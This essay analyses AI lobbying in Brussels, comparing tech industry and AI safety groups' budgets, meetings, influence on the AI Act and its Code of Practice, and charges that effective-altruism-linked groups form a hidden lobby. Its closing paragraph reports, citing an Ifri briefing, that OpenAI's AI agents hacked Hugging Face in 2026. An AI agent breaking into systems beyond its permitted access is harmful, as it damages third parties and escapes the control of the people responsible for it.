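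The industry isn't uniformly opposed to safety groups, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have all added to the recent rise in spending. In the Agence France-Presse report *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, Rojas (2026) describes Anthropic's message in Washington as one of AI safety and tighter regulation. If Anthropic argues the same way in Brussels, some of the €151 million funds lobbying for positions that safety groups share.

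Press coverage tends to give the industry's budget without a safety group's for comparison. Rojas, for example, cites the €151 million but no nonprofit figure. The nearest thing to a direct comparison concerns American elections. Von Eynern and Schnock report in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* that Brad Carson, who co-founded the Public First network that backs candidates in favour of AI safeguards, put his side's money at $50 million and its opponents' at $100 million. They add that the opposing network, Leading the Future, and its affiliates raised $125 million in the last five months of 2025. Even with that higher figure, the ratio is 2.5 to 1, a much smaller gap than in Brussels, though election spending and lobbying are different activities.

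### Who got the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings about AI in 2023, while the institutions were negotiating the Act. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's register entry listed seven high-level meetings in nearly four years.

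The imbalance was smaller in Parliament. MEPs declared 277 meetings on AI, of which 185, or about two thirds, were with industry, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about a tenth. MEPs declared the most meetings, 67, in March 2023, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

For the Parliament figures, the observatory used meeting records that the website Parltrack had collected by 12 October 2023 and searched them for "AI" and similar terms in any language. This search would miss meetings with vague titles, and most MEPs did not yet have to publish their meetings. The study also came out before the final deal, so its Commission count probably leaves out the conversations that The Future Society had with Commissioners' cabinets in late November. Two or three extra meetings wouldn't change the overall comparison.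 "Civil society" also includes digital rights groups and consumer organisations, so AI safety groups had only part of its small share.

Newer data cover all subjects, not just AI. Transparency International EU counted 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and April 2026. That is more than in the whole of the previous five-year term, mainly because many more officials now have to publish their meetings. NGOs make up 27% of registrants but took part in only 16% of the meetings. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests.

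The tech industry alone had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). A Financial Times count of meetings with the two institutions since the 2024 European elections puts Google at 302, Apple at 257 and Amazon at 239, according to *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). No individual European company had as many.

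### The Code of Practice workshops

A count of meetings gives the same weight to a large online briefing and a private talk with the person drafting the text. The drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which began in September 2024, shows why that matters. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write it and let about 1,000 people comment, according to Euronews (2025). Companies were a minority by headcount, and Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

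But the developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on interviews with participants and leaked lobby papers, reports that about 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and never received the promised minutes. In the general sessions, they submitted questions in advance through an app, where other participants voted on them, and they couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

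There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, since only the developers know in detail how they test their models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. But this doesn't explain the missing minutes or the late date of the other workshop. It also doesn't explain why, as Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process.

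Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two watchdogs also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. This evidence is weaker, because insiders told the observatory that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, and a professor of public management it consulted said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

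The drafts did move towards the companies' positions. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make "reasonable efforts". These changes mainly hurt rights groups and authors. Loss of human oversight, a central worry of AI safety groups, was among the risks that the second draft required developers to address, and the observatory reports no similar weakening there. Safety and security is one of the final code's three subjects, alongside transparency and copyright, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

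Money explains only part of the companies' advantage. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. A code that no large developer signs is useless, so the drafters had to consider Meta's opinion whatever it spent on lobbying, and no safety group can make a similar threat.

### Did the bigger spenders win?

In November 2022 Politico reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments over the AI Act to the Future of Life Institute, which then had three people in Brussels. According to NEWS.am's account of the article, most people thought the institute was effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, called its staff pragmatic and praised their legal and technical expertise, but found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". His praise is more convincing because Voss was sceptical of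 strict rules for chatbots.

Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* described almost the same stage of the negotiations as a success for industry. It argued that lobbying had led both Parliament and the Council to postpone the question of general-purpose AI and to narrow the definition of an AI system.

Both accounts can be right. The Council's text of December 2022 brought general-purpose models into the law, as the institute wanted, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. The companies, which wanted the duties to fall on whoever deploys a model, had thus kept the details open.

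The final Act can be read in the same two ways. In October 2023 Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models, but the Act includes one. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer must test it and reduce those risks (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft did better, since it had wanted the law to focus on the most capable models. It had also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. The companies seem to have got most of what they wanted on independent assessment. Negotiators had considered regular outside vetting of the top tier, yet in 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still asking for independent assessment through the code of practice.

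Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) maintained after the deal that Big Tech and European start-ups had weakened the Act. Fortune (2023) found that both tech lobbyists and rights activists were unhappy with it. Their unhappiness is poor evidence that the result was fair, because lobbyists have good reason to sound disappointed, but it is consistent with neither side getting its way.

Lobbying budgets were a bad guide to influence in those last months. The most serious threat to the rules for general-purpose models came from France, Germany and Italy. France was defending Mistral, a start-up with eighteen employees that was advised by Cédric O, a former French digital minister. With the French government's support, Mistral came closer to stopping the rules than Google did with its ten Commission meetings.

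Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act inside the Commission, blames the arrival of ChatGPT for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". ChatGPT probably does explain much of why Parliament went further in 2023, but not the earlier gains, because Parliament was already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, months before the launch. The institute probably deserves some credit for that, though the evidence is a journalist's judgement, an adviser's praise and the institute's own claims.

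Industry has done better since. The Commission held five workshops while preparing the Digital Omnibus, its package of changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. Of 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl. *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) summarises an analysis in which the two watchdogs argue that the proposal closely follows the industry's demands. The match doesn't prove that lobbying shaped the proposal, since the Commission had already made deregulation a priority after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. Von Eynern and Schnock report that, in the first results of the talks on the AI Act, negotiators kept the delay to the rules for high-risk systems but restored a duty to register those systems, which the Commission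 had wanted to relax.

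## Are AI safety groups a "hidden lobby" in Brussels?

The best-known AI safety groups are mostly not a hidden lobby. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society are both on the Transparency Register, name their large funders and state their goals publicly. The charge is stronger about money that passes through intermediary foundations, or about the backgrounds of the officials who now enforce the AI Act, because the register covers neither.

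### Who makes the charge

"Hidden lobby" is a label for several complaints rather than a quotation from a well-known critic. The closest wording comes from the United States. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says of the network's influence on Congress, "It's all kind of hidden." In Brussels, Corporate Europe Observatory has also described AI lobbying as "covert", but it was accusing technology companies, in a February 2023 report subtitled "Big Tech's covert defanging of Europe's AI Act".

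Politico's November 2022 profile of the Future of Life Institute makes the institute look influential but hardly secretive. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who praised its staff, clearly knew who they were and what they wanted.

Later critics have been harsher, and several focus on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its members and funders prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Critics complain that safety groups conceal their funders, that they gain influence through grants, fellowships and sympathetic officials, that effective altruism sets the agenda without anyone declaring it, and that warnings of human extinction help large AI companies. These complaints need different evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

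### Are the funders concealed?

The two groups name their direct funders, but the names don't always show who the money originally came from. In 2023, more than half of The Future Society's budget came from DALHAP Investments Limited and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. LobbyFacts' archived copy of the society's entry gives only a name and an amount for each. The community foundation manages charitable funds for many separate donors, so a reader can't tell whose money it passed on. The society broke no rule, because groups have to name their contributors but not the people behind them.

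The Future of Life Institute's main donor, the Lightcone Foundation, raises the same problem. The institute's entry in the German lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026), describes Lightcone's gift as an unrestricted donation and does not mention Vitalik Buterin, who probably provided the money.

In this case, though, other public records supply most of the missing information. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation*, which summarises the foundation's US tax filing for 2022, shows assets of $147.7 million and a single outgoing grant of $10 million. Those figures are consistent with a start-up grant of $162.6 million from the institute that year, after subtracting the $10 million and a modest fall in value. According to the filing, Lightcone exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, one of the institute's sister organisations.

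An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's finances page also suggests that the institute treats Lightcone's money as its own endowment. The page listed only $85,000 in income from "individual and new donors" for 2024, although Lightcone gave about €20 million that year. The records are untidy, but they don't look like an attempt to hide Buterin, whom the institute publicly names as its largest donor.

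Grants from one lobby group to another are easier to miss. The Future of Life Institute announced a $365,000 grant to The Future Society in December 2023 and another of $120,000 in April 2024. Both were for general support, so the society could spend the money on its EU work or on anything else. The first grant made the institute one of the society's declared funders. The society could leave the second out of its next entry without breaking any rule, because $120,000 is well under 10% of its budget. Neither grant would appear in the institute's own entry, since the form has no field for grants that registrants make.

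The society's entry lists the first grant as €365,000, but the institute announced it as $365,000. The society seems to have copied the dollar figure into a form that asks for euros, and the correct amount would have been about €340,000. If it did the same with the rest of its accounts, its whole declared budget is several per cent too high.

The Future of Life Institute's main answer to questions about its funders is that they have no say in its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who is also a director. The institute acknowledged on an older version of its finances page that Tallinn influenced its positions as a donor. On the current page, it stresses that he is only one of several directors. The current wording is softer, but the institute discloses in both versions that a past donor has a say in policy.

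Groups that worry more about discrimination or surveillance also depend on philanthropy. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) presents philanthropic money as leaving organisations free to pursue their missions. Private funding alone is therefore a poor reason to single out the safety groups. It would be fairer to check how far back every group's disclosures trace its money.

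Nonprofits in other fields have faced similar accusations. In January 2025 some MEPs suggested that the Commission had paid environmental organisations to lobby Parliament on its behalf, and claimed that these groups weren't using the Transparency Register properly. Hundreds of organisations, including Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU, rejected both claims in an open letter, the European Civic Forum's *Unprecedented Attacks on NGOs in the EU* (2025). They said civil society had campaigned for the EU's transparency measures and had been among the first to adopt them.

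That reply is fair as an account of the history, but it doesn't show that any particular register entry is accurate, and the European Court of Auditors found weaknesses in how self-described NGOs register. The argument about environmental groups also concerned public money, €15.6 million a year in EU grants. The Future of Life Institute takes no government money, so the accusation of lobbying the EU with EU funds doesn't apply to it.

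### Grants, fellowships and officials' backgrounds

The best-documented case of influence through staffing is American. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation alongside the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow.

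Horizon's director replied that the programme had no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said that candidates didn't need any particular worldview. The Washington Examiner later reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that some fellows had worked on policies that matter to effective altruists.

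Horizon published its fellows' biographies, so the fellowships weren't secret. Another episode in the Politico report fits the word "hidden" better. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND think tank, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said he made the request because the document wasn't final.

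AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the harms of automated systems, put the American case in European terms in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper asks readers to imagine that a foundation pays for an adviser to an MEP, who then becomes chair of the committee writing the EU's AI law. It adds that the American arrangement was less transparent than EU lobbying rules typically require.

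That slightly overrates the Transparency Register, whose form has no field for people a registrant pays to work in a politician's office. MEPs must name outsiders who provide them with staff, but they do so in their own declarations of interests, so a reader would have to know which MEP to look up. Loi and colleagues also give no example of such a placement in Brussels.

The complaint about Brussels concerns the Commission's own staff. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He describes the movement as competing with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights to define which risks matter most. In his view, the movement's focus on catastrophe "holds increasing sway" and could affect how the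 Commission regulates AI companies.

How worrying this is depends on what counts as a link. An official might have worked for a group that the movement funds, received a grant from one of its donors, or just attended a few meetings as a student. Only the first two closely resemble a conflict of interest. The register would show none of these links, because it covers lobbyists, and officials stop being lobbyists when they join the Commission.

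Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told an MEP that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, and that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Her answer doesn't contradict Bertuzzi, since a cybersecurity engineer can also be an effective altruist, but it shows that the unit makes up less than a third of the office.

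Other explanations don't involve a campaign to place sympathisers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the office's difficulty in building a team to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe are probably more willing than others to accept a low salary to work on preventing one. The AI Act also requires the office to oversee "systemic risk" from the most capable models, so its safety unit would spend time on severe risks whoever worked there.

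At least one attempt to influence the appointments was public. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, published more than 100 days after work on setting up the office began, the Centre for Future Generations complained that the Commission had appointed neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. It cited Britain and the United States as models. Britain's AI safety institute had the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board, and the American one had hired Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher, to lead its safety work. Outsiders can read and dispute a published article more easily than they can check whether a funder or former colleague privately recommended a candidate.

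Similar concerns apply to think tanks with other kinds of funders. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns for fairer lobbying, responded to a journalistic investigation of think tank funding with *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks*. The nonprofit wants any think tank that stands between private funders and policymakers to disclose its funding and potential conflicts of interest. That standard would cover research at a Brussels think tank whether an AI safety group or Google paid for it.

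### Does effective altruism set an undeclared agenda?

Loi and colleagues object more to what they call an "illusion of neutrality" than to secrecy. They argue that prioritizing the risk of human extinction is a political choice, because it draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. But a group that warns about extinction can appear to have no politics, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

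Their objection is partly to the use of expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, which many effective altruists use to compare actions. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion future people has an expected value of a million lives, more than almost any policy could achieve for people alive today. Loi and colleagues point out that the probability in such a calculation comes from expert opinion, since nobody can observe how often AI destroys civilisations. They also argue that violations of people's dignity or rights are hard to include in the calculation at all, and so tend to be left out.

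This is a good criticism of relying on expected value alone, but it doesn't refute much of the case for AI safety. If AI had a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, not counting future generations. The 1% would still be a guess, but regulators often have to act on uncertain estimates of rare disasters, and ignoring a risk because its probability is uncertain amounts to guessing that the probability is close to zero.

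Loi and colleagues write that human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to cooperate against a later threat to humanity's survival. They consider this chain of events about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, but think it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

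AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously, and its position paper says highly capable models "already demand urgent governance". The Future of Life Institute wanted rules for the same kind of models. The two organisations disagree more about priorities and reasons than about whether the most powerful AI systems need regulating.

The groups also appear to declare their agenda. The Future of Life Institute describes itself on its AI Act website as working to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The Future Society's register entry gives its mission as aligning AI "through better governance" and mentions a focus on advanced systems. The entry doesn't mention effective altruism, but the form has no question about philosophical beliefs, and an organisation can share a concern with a movement without being part of it.

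The institute doesn't depend on money from Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known AI funder. Open Philanthropy's four latest listed grants to the institute, from 2017 to 2020, add up to $626,000, less than a thousandth of the value of Buterin's gift. The institute could still share the movement's ideas without relying on this funder.

The strongest evidence that catastrophic risks displaced other concerns in Brussels is the code of practice, whose drafters downgraded discrimination but apparently not loss of human oversight. But Google and Microsoft had asked for the downgrade, so the companies are a more likely cause than the safety groups. The AI Act as a whole is evidence against displacement, because its rules for general-purpose models were added to its bans and its duties on high-risk uses.

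### Do extinction warnings help the AI companies?

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that talk of existential risk helps AI companies. He compares them with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for ever more research into the harm cigarettes cause. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

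Kayser-Bril cites the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training powerful AI. Elon Musk and other executives supported the letter, but none of them paused training. In a speech that September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction from a second letter, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act "a few months later". He may mean the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

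The argument is stronger against the executives than against the safety groups. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter, was asking for binding rules in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Big Tech was lobbying to avoid or minimise those rules. It also obtained a confidential paper on the code of practice in which Meta was still complaining of "regulatory overreach" in early 2025. This is evidence against the idea that the safety groups were working for the companies.

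The groups could still help the largest companies unintentionally. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most advanced models impose costs on companies that already have vast resources and don't affect smaller developers.

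The AI Act is closer to the spokesman's description than to Raji's. It has no general licensing system for AI models, and its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only above a very high level of computing power. A start-up that hopes to cross that level might still see the duties as a barrier.

Some of the ties between safety advocates and AI companies are real. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and has promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies, but it says on its AI Act website that it "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions". The page still describes the Act as a proposal, so the statement may be out of date. It still matters because a company can influence a group's position without giving the group money.

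American critics of effective altruism disagree about whose side it is on. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the Trump administration has attacked the movement for spreading "doom". Both criticisms are about a broad movement and provide little evidence of what a particular nonprofit asked for in Brussels.

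The companies have also changed their message. According to *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, Pajot's briefing for the French research institute Ifri, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and the large AI companies are now calling together for a pause and for regulation. This makes Kayser-Bril's suspicion easier to believe than in 2023, when the companies were fighting the rules that the safety groups wanted. But the attack also weakens his claim, made in April 2026, that the industry's warnings owed more to *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than to facts.
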